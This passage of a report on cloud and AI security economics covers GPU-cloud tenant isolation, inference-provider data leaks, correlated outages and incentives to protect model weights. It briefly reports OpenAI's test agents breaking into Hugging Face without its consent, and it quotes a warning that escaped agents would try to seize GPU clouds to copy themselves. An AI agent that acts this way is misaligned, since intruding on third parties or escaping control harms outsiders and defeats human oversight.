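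A large buyer independently reached a similar judgment. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, evaluated several leading GPU clouds and found only one secure enough for his customers' work (Prior, 2026, *Databricks Founder Exposes Security Weaknesses At Major Neoclouds*). He wrote that some of the others "lack basic understanding of tenant isolation mechanisms". The one he found secure enough appears to be Nebius, which had already announced Databricks as a customer. This is one executive's account, and no method was published, but Databricks had good reason to look closely because it would suffer from a bad choice.

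Large, established companies are vulnerable too. Intruders had access to Brev, Nvidia's cloud platform for developers, from October 4 to 20, 2026, according to *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys* (Tom's Hardware). The intruders might have seen keys to customers' machines. Nvidia replaced those keys and found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

### Why known problems stayed unfixed

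A cluster earns nothing until a customer is using it, which gives providers a reason to rush security checks. Suppose a provider rents out 1,000 chips at $2 an hour each. Another week of checks would cost it $336,000 in rent. Suppose also that a breach would cost the provider $4 million and everyone else $16 million, and that the checks would reduce the chance of one from 10% to 5%. They would then cut the provider's expected losses by $200,000 and everyone else's by $800,000. The total benefit is about three times the cost, but the provider would expect to lose $136,000 by running the checks.

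These numbers are invented, except for the fourfold ratio of outside to private losses, which matches the estimate for NotPetya. The outside losses could also extend well beyond tenants. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever warned that agents escaping control would next try to take over a GPU cloud to run more copies of themselves. Nanos, Harshe and Kruse quote the warning and say SemiAnalysis's own security findings prompted it.

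Hurry is a weaker explanation for flaws that have been public for years. In March 2025, Patel and colleagues published a list of the keys that providers must set to separate tenants on the network between GPUs, and advised customers to require them in their contracts. SemiAnalysis later still found clusters without them. Nanos and colleagues report that only a handful of the providers they tested had an automatic system for tracking newly announced flaws. Most of the rest installed updates on a fixed schedule, monthly or less often.

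A monthly schedule gives attackers weeks to use a flaw after its announcement. The risk seems to have grown since the summer. By the end of November, Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) were describing GPU clouds and inference providers as targets in *Cybersecurity Monday*, which lists recent breaches at two of them, Lightning AI and Fireworks. SemiAnalysis also sells research on this market, but the breaches are a matter of record.

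Few GPU clouds pay outsiders to find their flaws. Many technology companies run bug bounty programs, which reward people who report a flaw privately instead of selling or exploiting it. Nanos and colleagues knew of only one GPU cloud with a paid program, Together. The others offered at best an address for reports. Microsoft and Google pay six-figure sums for the most serious flaws, but Nanos and colleagues criticize Amazon and Oracle for being much less generous, so not all hyperscalers are better. A provider without a bounty program may still have good security, since it may employ its own testers.

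Providers also have an incentive to manage how secure they look. In 2025, SemiAnalysis found that one provider's network exposed other customers' machines, and later published the finding. In April 2026, the provider's marketing team asked SemiAnalysis twice to remove or reword the sentence about it, saying that it could damage the brand. SemiAnalysis kept the finding but corrected the month of the test. The marketing team said the provider's engineers had fixed the problem by the end of 2025, so the team was not trying to hide a continuing danger. But if it had succeeded, future customers would have lost one of the few public facts about the provider's security record.

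Nanos and colleagues say that telling customers and investors about an uncooperative provider led to a good outcome every time. This supports the economic argument that providers respond once a flaw can cost them sales. However, the testers are judging their own tactic, and they do not say how often they used it.

Poor incentives cannot explain everything the testers found. On the network where they could see 80 machines, they could not connect their own four, so the provider was failing to deliver the service it sold. Because that mistake hurt the provider as well as its tenants, a lack of skill is a better explanation. Patel and colleagues likewise blamed a general lack of awareness about the network keys and a shortage of public documentation from Nvidia. Better documentation would help even if nobody's share of the losses changed, but a provider that bore more of the losses would also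 have more reason to hire people who understood the equipment.

The maker of vCluster gives a similar explanation in *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026). It accepts the findings but says that the provider ignored the company's documentation. According to that documentation, providers with outside customers should give each tenant its own machines. The company designed the shared arrangement in 2021 for use inside large companies, whose departments can tolerate weaker separation. It adds that most operators are designing isolation for the first time, under pressure to earn money quickly from new equipment.

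vCluster also says that it can't control how people configure its software, much as a cloud provider might say about its tenants. Its defense is plausible, since Nanos and colleagues agree that the provider went against the documentation. But the option it recommends became generally available only in August 2025, and the provider's software was more than two years old when SemiAnalysis tested it. The provider would therefore have had to update before it could follow the advice. The company sells products that support the recommended design, so it benefits from the lesson it draws. It also helped the provider to redesign its system before the article appeared.

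### From GPU cloud to inference provider to end user

A growing number of GPU clouds sell AI models' answers from the same machines they rent to tenants, and others rent to inference providers. Nanos and colleagues found a prominent inference provider among the other tenants of the cluster with the shared management system. It served open-weight models, which anyone can download, to the public. Some of its customers came through OpenRouter, a service that distributes requests among many inference providers. Any tenant of the GPU cloud could have used a simple attack to read personal information in those requests.

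An intruder might also have been able to change a model's answers. Some programmers let AI agents act on those answers without asking for approval, so an altered answer could put malicious software on a programmer's computer. The damage would then extend to a company that had never rented from the GPU cloud.

The users of an app built this way depend on the app's developer, OpenRouter, the inference provider and the GPU cloud, but may have heard only of the developer. Each company has a contract with its direct supplier and doesn't have to tell its customers who that supplier buys from. OpenRouter may also send two requests from the same person to different providers. If someone copies a request, the user still gets the answer as usual and doesn't notice. SemiAnalysis named neither the GPU cloud nor the inference provider, so the users of both may still not know that they were exposed.

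This extends the lemons problem along the chain. A user who values privacy can choose a different app but cannot tell whether it runs on a safer GPU cloud, so the inference provider gains little from paying for that extra safety. The chain is also a weakest-link case, and the people a breach would harm do not know which company is the weakest.

The security company Dragos found a way to detect leaks without knowing who was in the chain. Dragos researchers sent about two million requests to widely used AI services over several months, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Each request contained a unique web address and fake login details for an empty Amazon cloud account. If a person or program tried to use the login details, the researchers knew which request it had read. At least three inference providers showed signs of leaking customers'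 data. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the thefts went on for months.

This test detects thefts that have happened, whereas SemiAnalysis found weaknesses that someone might exploit. It will miss a thief who copies requests without trying the logins, so the true number could be higher than three. We also can't tell from a stolen login alone which company in the chain lost it, or calculate a failure rate without knowing how many providers were tested.

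OpenRouter responded by removing three providers, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It also withdrew the "zero data retention" privacy label from 125 of the connections through which providers offer particular models. The label means that a provider does not routinely keep requests after answering them, but it offers no protection from an intruder who copies requests as they arrive. Some withdrawals were precautionary, so 125 is not a count of leaks. OpenRouter notified customers who might have been affected and said it was adapting the researchers' method for ongoing tests. By December 1, it had not named the three providers.

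OpenRouter deals with many inference providers and could send business away from any that did poorly on its tests. That could push providers to improve their security in a way that individual users can't. It would affect the GPU clouds only indirectly, if inference providers that lost business moved to safer machines.

A breach in October 2026 showed how a loss can pass along such a chain. Fireworks AI is an inference provider with more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that on October 23 criminals attacked an outside cloud company that hosted some of Fireworks' development machines, and used that access the next day to reach the machines and customers' data. The stolen material included tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data, according to a person familiar with the matter cited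 in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

One of the customers was Notion, which makes software for notes and documents. Notion had used Fireworks to run open-weight models inside its product and to classify how its customers used AI. Greig reports that Fireworks first notified Notion on November 2, nine days after the intruders reached the development machines, and warned it on November 6 that the intruders might have seen its customers' data. Arghire (2026) reports in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* that the intruders got chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. Notion's customers wrote those chats and had no say in where Fireworks kept its machines.

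Fireworks had already suffered an intrusion in early October, when someone misused its internal credentials. Uber and the coding company Cursor also trace breaches to Fireworks, and Uber's exposed drivers' license details. But *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) points out that no public statement confirms that one intrusion caused all three customers' losses, so it would be wrong to blame them all on the outside cloud company.

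The two breaches had not obviously harmed Fireworks's standing with investors. The company was valued at $17.5 billion in July, and Claims Journal reported on November 10 that it was discussing new funding at a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion. The talks may have begun before investors knew the extent of the damage, and the final valuation could be lower. But if Fireworks raises money at about double its July valuation, the breaches will have given it little financial reason to spend more on preventing another.

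### How large tenants protect themselves

The largest AI developers rent whole physical servers, known as bare metal, instead of using the virtual machines or containers of the ordinary shared service, according to Nanos and colleagues. They also insist on "zero-trust" rules, under which being inside the network is not enough to get access. The provider's staff can generally read information about the developer's systems but cannot change them.

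These measures would have stopped or limited several of the failures in the tests. A tenant with a server to itself has no neighbor on that server who could break out of a container. If the provider's staff can't change the tenant's systems, someone who steals a staff member's key can't either. A provider's master key, like the one on the second badly separated network, would be much less dangerous.

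Tenants who rent whole servers still face some shared risks, because they may share a network and the server may have had an earlier tenant. Many GPU servers contain a network card with its own small computer, which the provider uses to control traffic and keep customers separate. By default, Nvidia's cards can be changed by whoever administers the server, who is often the tenant in a whole-server rental. Nanos and colleagues checked for this problem at only a handful of providers and found at least one server whose card was left open to such changes. Tampering with the card can persist after the provider wipes the server, so it could affect the next tenant.

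Large tenants can also protect themselves for a much smaller share of what they spend on computing. A developer that rents $1 billion of computing a year could employ 50 security engineers at $200,000 each for 1% of that. A start-up that rents eight chips at $2 an hour each spends about $140,000 a year, less than the salary of one such engineer, so it has to accept the provider's isolation or pay more for a provider it trusts.

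In 2025, Patel and colleagues found that large companies rented mainly from hyperscalers and CoreWeave, and examined other GPU clouds more strictly. Many had no security checklist because they assumed that any cloud would match the hyperscalers. Many small GPU clouds lacked even a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. The talk summarized in Gladney (2026), *Pattern matching and head scratching with our new friends The Neoclouds*, describes customers' security teams as overwhelmed by the rush to adopt these services, although the underlying problems are familiar from other clouds.

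If the largest tenants bring their own security, they have less reason to press the provider to improve the shared service, which they do not use. Small tenants may then lose their most influential allies, and the provider can keep its biggest customers satisfied while small tenants remain exposed.

CoreWeave's history suggests that demanding customers can also improve security for others. It once separated tenants within a shared management system, which SemiAnalysis considered insecure, but later gave each tenant its own. The replacement took years and a large team to build, according to vCluster, whose software CoreWeave had used in the older design. Patel and colleagues say that CoreWeave had to prove its security to win large companies, and that it succeeded with customers such as the trading firm Jane Street. They don't show that those customers caused the redesign, but smaller tenants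 on the new system also got the stronger separation.

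## How one provider's failure becomes many customers' loss

When CoreWeave gave each tenant its own management system, both small and large customers benefited. Weaknesses in a shared system also affect customers of all sizes. One stolen key or faulty update can hurt thousands of them on the same day, however careful they have been.

### Losses that arrive together

Losses are correlated when they tend to happen together, usually because the same fault causes them. Suppose each of a provider's 1,000 tenants has a 1% chance this year of a breach that would cost it $100,000. If each tenant's risk comes from its own staff's passwords, the breaches are independent. But if one key opens every tenant's data, and a thief has a 1% chance of getting it, either all the tenants suffer a breach or none do.

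| | Separate passwords | One shared key |
|---|---|---|
| Average total loss per year | $1 million | $1 million |
| Typical year | About 10 tenants lose $1 million in total | Nobody loses anything |
| Bad year | More than 20 tenants suffer a breach (less than a 0.2% chance) | All 1,000 tenants lose $100 million in total (a 1% chance) |

Each tenant expects to lose $1,000 a year whether the provider uses separate passwords or a shared key. But the shared key weakens the provider's incentive to prevent losses, even if its contracts make it repay them in full. Suppose the provider is worth $20 million. With separate passwords, it would pay out about $1 million a year. With a shared key, it would owe $100 million in one year out of 100 but could pay only $20 million before going bankrupt, so its average payment would be $200,000 a year. It would therefore have a fifth as much financial reason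 to prevent the loss, and its tenants would bear the remaining $800,000 a year on average.

Dividing the tenants among ten keys would restore most of the incentive if a thief had to steal each key separately. The average loss would still be $1 million a year, but each theft would cost $10 million, which the provider could pay. The chance of at least one theft in a year would rise from 1% to almost 10%. If the provider kept all ten keys in the same place, one theft could still expose every tenant.

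The example assumes that a breach costs a tenant the same amount no matter how many other tenants are breached. A tenant can lose more when others fail at the same time. A hospital whose computers fail can send patients to another hospital, but not if that hospital depends on the same provider.

### Attacks, accidents and fault

Five cases show what customers can share without having much control over it.

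| Case | Cause | Who was at fault | What customers shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Exchange Online, 2023 | Attack | Provider | A key that could open almost any account |
| Snowflake, 2024 | Attack | Mainly customers | A service that let them log in with only a password |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Accident | Supplier | An automatic software update |
| Amazon Web Services, 2025 | Accident | Provider | The system that tells programs where to find a database |
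| Microsoft 365, 2026 | Accident | Provider | Servers that carry email and other traffic |

Accidents cause most large outages. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's major failures mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. One exception was the drone attacks that damaged Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (Millward, 2026) reports that Splunk, which sells monitoring software, attributes about 30% of companies' downtime events to security incidents.

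### The stolen key at Microsoft

In May and June 2023, a group linked to the Chinese government read email in Microsoft's Exchange Online service. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, published its findings in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The intruders had a signing key, which Microsoft uses to certify that someone has logged in. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but a software flaw let it work for organizations' accounts too. With the key and the flaw, the group could get into essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

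The intruders read mail at 22 organizations and in 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and about 60,000 emails were taken from the State Department alone. The intruders used only a small part of their access, so the risk to Microsoft's other customers was greater than the actual harm suggests.

Customers could not have prevented the theft, and only some could detect it. The State Department noticed the intrusion because it had bought a more expensive license that included detailed records of who had opened which mailbox, and had written its own alert to search them. It told Microsoft on June 16. The Commerce Department had not bought the license. When the department learned of the intrusion a week later, Microsoft could not supply the earlier records because it had never collected them. British victims had the same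 problem.

The State Department's spending also helped victims that had not paid for the records, because one customer's alert was enough to start the investigation for all of them. In Hirshleifer's classification, this made detection a best-shot case. Charging extra for the records made such an alert less likely. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that all cloud providers include the records at no extra cost, which Microsoft had recently begun to do.

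The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's "security culture was inadequate". Other large providers had protections that Microsoft lacked. Amazon and Oracle, for example, used separate keys for each customer, which limits how many customers one theft can expose. Google replaced keys automatically where it could and recorded many of the login passes it issued so it could recognize forgeries. Since its competitors could afford these measures, Microsoft presumably could too.

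Microsoft had planned to retire the stolen key in March 2021. It replaced such keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether that year after the process contributed to a major outage. Customers notice an outage within minutes but can't see that a key is too old, so a provider that responds mainly to complaints will worry more about outages than old keys. The Board did not say that Microsoft reasoned this way, but it criticized the company for stopping the replacements without prioritizing an automatic system.

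The Board gave no figure for any compensation to the victims, and it would be hard to put a price on diplomatic email. Taxpayers paid for some of the response, including the FBI's work to contact the account owners it had identified, which was needed partly because some had mistaken Microsoft's warnings for spam. Microsoft also left an inaccurate explanation of the theft on its website for six months. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key, so customers could not tell whether a similar theft might happen again.

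### Customers who made the same mistake

In the 2024 Snowflake thefts, criminals got into customers' accounts with passwords that malicious software had collected from the computers of customers and their contractors. The companies that lost data did not share a single stolen key, but their accounts all lacked a second login step. Snowflake and the security firm Mandiant warned about 165 organizations that they might be affected. The customers bore the first costs because they had to investigate and notify the people whose records had leaked.

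Each customer made its own mistake, which would normally produce independent losses. The losses happened together because Snowflake gave every customer the same risky option, and the criminals could reuse one method against all of them. Snowflake later made a second login step the default for new accounts. This supports Mogull's view that providers move toward safer settings when they are blamed for customers' mistakes, although here too the improvement came after the loss.

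A supplier's failure can also harm its customers' customers. In 2025, thieves used a breach of Drift, a sales chatbot, to take data from hundreds of organizations. One was Cloudflare, which provides security and other internet services to websites. Cloudflare told its customers to treat any passwords or keys they had pasted into support requests as stolen. Those customers had no say in Cloudflare's choice of chatbot.

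A cloud customer can also host others. In March 2026, intruders took data from the European Commission's website platform on Amazon's cloud. The attackers claimed to have taken 350 gigabytes, but the Commission confirmed only that they had taken some data. CERT-EU, which handles security incidents for EU institutions, published an account of the breach. webhosting.today (2026) described it as a failure on the customer's side, but the Commission still had to notify other EU bodies that might be affected.

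### Faulty updates and failed control systems

CrowdStrike's security software updates automatically on customers' computers. This protects customers quickly against new attacks but also exposes them all to the same mistake. In July 2024, an update contained 21 fields of data where the program expected 20, according to Actuarial Review, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. The cloud insurance firm Parametrix estimated US losses at more than $5 billion.

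CrowdStrike bore much less of the loss than its customers did. Its net retention later fell, which cost it about $240 million a year in revenue, or roughly 5% of the estimated US loss, and the outage may have caused only part of that fall. Lawsuits could increase CrowdStrike's share.

Amazon's outage on October 19 and 20, 2025 began in a system designed to withstand failures. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the system runs three copies of a program that updates the network addresses other programs use to find a database service in Northern Virginia. One copy fell behind and replaced the current addresses with an old set. Another copy then deleted that set because it was out of date, which left the database service with no address. The extra copies protected the system if one broke down, but not against a design flaw that all three shared.

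Amazon restored the database in less than three hours, but many other Amazon services depended on it. Customers had trouble starting new virtual machines for about 14 hours, although those already running stayed up. Some customers outside the region could not sign in, and customers could not submit support requests for almost three hours. Customers that kept copies of their databases in other regions could still use those copies, so paying for a backup elsewhere gave partial protection.

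Parametrix estimated that the AWS outage cost US companies between $500 million and $650 million, according to Insurance Edge's *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs* (2025). CyberCube, another risk-modeling firm, estimated that the outage probably affected more than 2,000 large organizations and possibly 70,000 organizations in total, according to CIR Magazine's *AWS outage*. Dividing the losses by 70,000 gives an average of less than $10,000 per organization, but this is only a rough figure because the two firms used different methods and CyberCube included companies outside the United States.

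A loss of that size is rarely worth a legal dispute for a single customer, even when losses across all customers total hundreds of millions of dollars. Risk & Insurance's *AWS Outage Loss Estimates Range from $38M to $581M* reports that CyberCube expected Amazon to reimburse companies to avoid litigation, and that many organizations might not bother to claim. Amazon apologized in its own account of the outage but did not mention compensation. Small firms have little power to negotiate better terms in advance, according to *AWS Outage Shows Vendor Dependency Risks* (Coyer and Alafriz, 2025).

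Microsoft's outage of November 12, 2026 also came from a hidden flaw in shared equipment. Microsoft (2026) attributes it to a Windows defect that made the servers carrying Exchange Online traffic stop responding under heavy load. The load was heavy because maintenance had reduced the number of servers, Microsoft had moved Teams traffic onto them, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft says the servers would have handled this load without the defect. Kelly (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage*, reports that Microsoft had encountered the bug before, so it may have been able to prevent the failure.

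Microsoft's outage lasted more than 24 hours and affected police departments, schools and governments, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Haranas. Ehsan (2026), in *We Let the World Down*, cites an outside estimate that it could cost Microsoft nearly $500 million, far more than a senior Microsoft executive's figure. CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) reports Anderson Economic Group's estimate that this and other recent outages cost the United States more than $6 billion. If Microsoft's outage accounted for half of that, it would have cost the US economy more than $3 billion, about six times the outside estimate of Microsoft's own loss.

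These estimates may overstate the lasting damage from short outages. In SIU News' *SIU experts* (2026), the economist Kevin Sylwester argues that if activity rebounds the next day, the total economic effect will be small. An office worker can send Thursday's email on Friday, though a shop may never recover a missed sale. Parametrix and CyberCube also sell products related to cloud risk, so they benefit when companies take such losses seriously. Catching up on missed work does less to reduce the cost of a breach, because a company can't make stolen information secret again.

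### How losses spread along supply chains

The NotPetya study by Crosignani and colleagues compares companies' reported profits before and after the attack, whereas loss estimates published soon after an outage usually rely on assumptions about what an hour of downtime costs. Russian military intelligence aimed NotPetya at Ukraine, but it also infected multinational firms whose Ukrainian offices used a compromised accounting program for their taxes.

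Crosignani and colleagues identified 233 customers of the eight listed companies that the attack hit directly. They compared each customer with companies of similar size in the same industry and country that did not buy from any of the eight. For example, they might compare a medical equipment maker that shipped through Maersk to a similar one that used another shipping line. This method, difference-in-differences, measures how much more one group changed than the other between 2014–2016 and 2017–2018.

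The customers' annual operating profit as a share of assets fell by 1.3 percentage points relative to the comparison group, a drop equal to about a quarter of the typical company's profit. Other ways of choosing the comparison group gave drops of 1.0 to 1.5 points. The attack is a convincing explanation for the difference because the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and customers had no obvious reason to choose suppliers based on whether a Ukrainian tax program would infect them.

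The total loss is much less certain. Crosignani and colleagues estimated it at $7.3 billion by applying the average fall of 1.3 points to customers of different sizes. The 95% confidence interval for that fall runs from about 0.1 to 2.5 points. Scaling the total to match gives a range from less than $1 billion to about $14 billion, compared with $1.8 billion for the companies hit directly. The fourfold ratio is therefore a reasonable central estimate, but the true ratio could be anywhere from below one to almost eight.

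The damage depended heavily on whether customers had other suppliers to turn to. Customers with at least five suppliers in the same industry as the company that was hit had no measurable fall in profits, while profits fell by 2.9 points for those with one to four. The losses did not measurably spread to the suppliers of the companies that were hit or to their customers' customers. Many affected customers used cash reserves and bank credit to cover their losses, and they did not cut jobs or investment. A small software company with no credit line might not have been able to do this.

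Within six months, customers had also formed 13% to 15% more new relationships with alternative suppliers than the comparison group, and in 2018 they were more likely to stop buying from the affected companies. This reaction is stronger than the low switching rates among British cloud customers would suggest, but hiring another shipping line is much easier than rebuilding software for a different cloud.

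One of the eight companies, Nuance, sold a cloud service that transcribed doctors' dictation for hospitals. It lost $68 million in revenue and spent $24 million on repairs. The study does not report the hospitals' losses separately, and most of the other companies were manufacturers or moved freight, so it gives no ratio of customers' losses to the provider's for a cloud outage.

### Whether concentration makes customers safer

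Schneier and Herr argue in an essay on Schneier on Security that the largest cloud companies make security decisions for so many people that one bad decision can quickly affect hundreds of millions. Using an older model, the data company Verisk estimated that US losses would total $15 billion if a top provider were offline for three to six days. Businesses outside the 1,000 largest would bear 63% of those losses.

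Concentration can also improve security, because much of the cost of security does not depend on the number of customers. A team that searches the hypervisor for flaws costs about the same whether the provider has 1,000 tenants or 10,000.

A cloud provider can also make repairs faster. Microsoft closed the intruders' route into Exchange Online for all its customers by the end of June 2023, within weeks of the State Department's warning. Before the NotPetya attack began, Microsoft had released a fix for one of the flaws the malware used, but each company had to install it. Many companies reportedly delay such updates for fear of disrupting their other software, and NotPetya could spread from unprotected computers to protected ones.

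Suppose one provider serves 10,000 tenants and spends $50 million a year on security, or $5,000 per tenant. Each year it has a 1% chance of a breach that exposes all of them. Now suppose instead that ten providers serve 1,000 tenants each. At the same $5,000 per tenant, each can spend only $5 million a year and has a 5% chance of a breach.

| | One large provider | Ten small providers |
|---|---|---|
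| Average number of tenants exposed per year | 100 | 500 |
| Chance of at least one breach in a year | 1% | 40% |
| Tenants exposed in a single breach | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The large provider is safer on average unless each tenant loses more than five times as much when all 10,000 fail together. Losses that much higher seem unlikely in a brief email outage if people can catch up the next day. They are more plausible in a long failure that stops hospitals and their usual alternatives at the same time. These figures are invented, and the real cases can't replace them because those cases attract attention for being large, while a breach at a small provider may never become public.

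Large providers can afford good security, but they don't always pay for it. Microsoft had ample money to replace its keys automatically but did not. Ten small providers are safer than one large one in a crisis only if they fail independently. SemiAnalysis found the same outdated Nvidia software at several GPU clouds, so one attacker might have used the same flaw against all of them. Splitting work between two clouds does not protect a tenant from a failure in software that both use.

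A large provider can limit how far a failure spreads without becoming smaller. It can give each customer a separate key, try updates on a few customers first and keep its regions from depending on one another. These measures cost the provider money and sometimes slow its work, while customers receive much of the benefit. In the earlier example, the provider worth $20 million would save only $200,000 a year by eliminating the risk from its shared key. It would therefore refuse to spend $500,000 a year to eliminate that risk, even though its customers' expected losses would fall by $800,000.

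## What insecure AI developers cost outsiders

An AI developer's failures can harm even people who have never dealt with the developer, whereas a company that rents from a cloud provider at least chose to depend on it. Someone who steals a model can use it against anyone. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in the test.

### What a developer loses and what others lose

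Stolen weights let a thief skip the most expensive part of building a model. The research institute RAND (2024) cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the pieces of words it processes. For $1 million, a thief with access to enough chips could have produced at least 200 billion tokens, or about 150 billion words.

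The developer mainly loses part of its lead, because a rival running the stolen copy has no training costs to recover and can charge less. But this loss may not last long. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage judged in early 2025 that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. Suppose a model earns $20 billion a year in profit and a stolen copy would take a fifth of that. If a better model replaces both after six months, the theft would cost the developer $2 billion.

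A stolen model can harm outsiders even after it is commercially obsolete. When a developer sells a model's answers, it can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. RAND points out that a thief can run the model with no restrictions or monitoring. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the thief could use it to attack hospitals or banks anywhere.

A rival state could also use a stolen model for military or economic purposes. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), worries most about authoritarian governments building models more powerful than American ones and using them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress their own people. Theft would only partly help a government do this, because it would match the developer on the day of the theft but need its own chips and researchers to get ahead.

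The loss to outsiders also depends on whose gains and losses are counted. If a state saves $5 billion on research by stealing a model, its competitors are worse off, but the world as a whole may not be. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, since anyone can use them for the cost of the computing. If a thief published a harmless model, the public might gain more than the developer lost. The case for protecting weights beyond the developer's own interest therefore applies only to models that could do serious harm or give a dangerous government an advantage.

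### Why a strong incentive can still be too weak

A developer that could lose $2 billion if its model weights were stolen has good reason to spend heavily on security. Suppose the chance of theft this year is 20% with no extra spending, and the first $10 million would halve it. Under the Gordon–Loeb formula used earlier, the developer would spend $53 million and reduce the chance to 3.2%. If the theft would also cost outsiders $18 billion, the best amount to spend for the developer and outsiders combined would be $190 million, which would reduce the chance to 1%. The additional $137 million would prevent expected losses of $432 million, but only $43 million of those losses would have fallen on the developer.

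The gap can be much larger when the thief is a government. An intelligence agency that uses a copy in secret takes no customers from the developer, and the public may never learn of the theft. Brundage notes that a company could then lose neither money nor reputation while its users and national security suffer. If the developer expected to lose only $200 million from such a theft, it would spend $10 million on security and accept a 10% chance of theft, although the best amount for everyone would still be about $180 million.

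These figures are invented, and Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses from their model. The example also treats each thief separately, although many defenses work against both criminals and spies. A developer that protects itself against commercial rivals will also make theft harder for a foreign agency, but it has little private reason to add defenses needed only against that agency. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) concludes that the US government should treat the security of leading AI companies as its own responsibility rather than a private business decision.

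### RAND's five security levels

RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and government, and identified 38 ways an attacker might get closer to a model's weights. They then defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker that a system at that level could probably stop.

| Level | What the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
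| 2 | Most professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Most standard operations by the leading state-sponsored groups |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

A company reaches level 1 mainly by using modern commercial products and requiring a second login step. Level 2 means doing the basics thoroughly, such as keeping weights only on servers and paying outsiders to test the defenses. At level 3, the few employees who can reach the weights work through software designed to prevent copying. Level 4 adds isolated storage for the weights and tight limits on how fast data can leave it.

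A developer that stops most operations, as level 4 requires, still faces considerable risk. RAND estimates that the leading groups can each carry out more than 100 standard operations a year. Suppose a developer faces 20 operations in a year and has a 95% chance of stopping each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one operation succeeds is 64%.

Governments also have large budgets for such work. RAND reports that the US Defense Department allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, and that estimates for North Korea range from $400 million to $800 million. States can reuse the tools they develop, so an additional attack may cost them little.

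Higher levels of security are expensive and slow a developer down. Level 3 requires an elite outside team to test the defenses and a program to detect disloyal employees. Level 4 adds more guards, specialized equipment and checks on the software inside all hardware. Brundage thinks the direct costs matter less than the delays. Restricting access to the weights prevents some researchers from contributing, and secrecy between teams means fewer people examine each problem.

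For example, 500 more security employees at $400,000 each would cost a developer $200 million a year. If the developer spends $10 billion a year on research and the new rules slow its researchers by 10%, it wastes another $1 billion a year. Nobody has established that level 4 would slow a developer by 10%, and the slowdown would depend on how well the developer designed the rules. Brundage uses 50% as an example of a slowdown that no company could accept, but says most security measures slow work far less.

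### Where developers stood in 2026

Two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 in late 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) takes this from a *Financial Times* story published on December 4. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same rating, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below level 3.

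The difference matters because a company at level 3 can probably stop organized criminals and its own employees, while one just below it might not reliably stop either. The companies' exact levels are uncertain because the ratings come from unnamed people and RAND's lists of measures are guidance that takes judgment to apply. But by all these accounts, neither company could reliably keep out a capable state. Brundage had expected this, writing that companies were improving gradually and doing "the most that they think they can afford".

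The *International AI Safety Report* stated that nobody had publicly documented a theft of model weights as of December 2025, and no confirmed theft appears to have become public since. However, RAND counts one certain and one arguable earlier leak of leading models, citing press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. Amodei also quotes US Vice President JD Vance as saying that authoritarian regimes have stolen AI and used it for military and surveillance purposes, but the quoted remark does not mention weights.

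The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-funded state attacks they knew about never became public. Most intrusions by such attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. A developer also has little to gain by announcing a theft that nobody else has noticed.

### How a race discourages security

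Competition can push developers toward weaker security even when they all want to protect their weights. Customers notice when a developer's next model is late, but they can't see how well the developer protects the current one. Brundage also points out that researchers annoyed by strict rules can move to a competitor.

Suppose two developers compete for $100 billion in profit and split it equally if they work at the same speed. With ordinary security, each expects to lose $5 billion to theft. Strict security reduces that loss to $1 billion and costs $1 billion to run. It also slows research, so if only one developer adopts it, the other takes $15 billion of the slower one's profit. The table shows what each developer earns, in billions of dollars.

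| | Other developer has strict security | Other developer has ordinary security |
|---|---|---|
| Developer has strict security | 48 | 33 |
| Developer has ordinary security | 60 | 45 |

Each developer earns more with ordinary security whatever the other does, so both choose it and earn $45 billion each. They would each earn $48 billion if both adopted strict security. Kunreuther and Heal found the same prisoner's dilemma when protection was expensive, but here the main cost of protection is the profit a slower developer loses to its rival.

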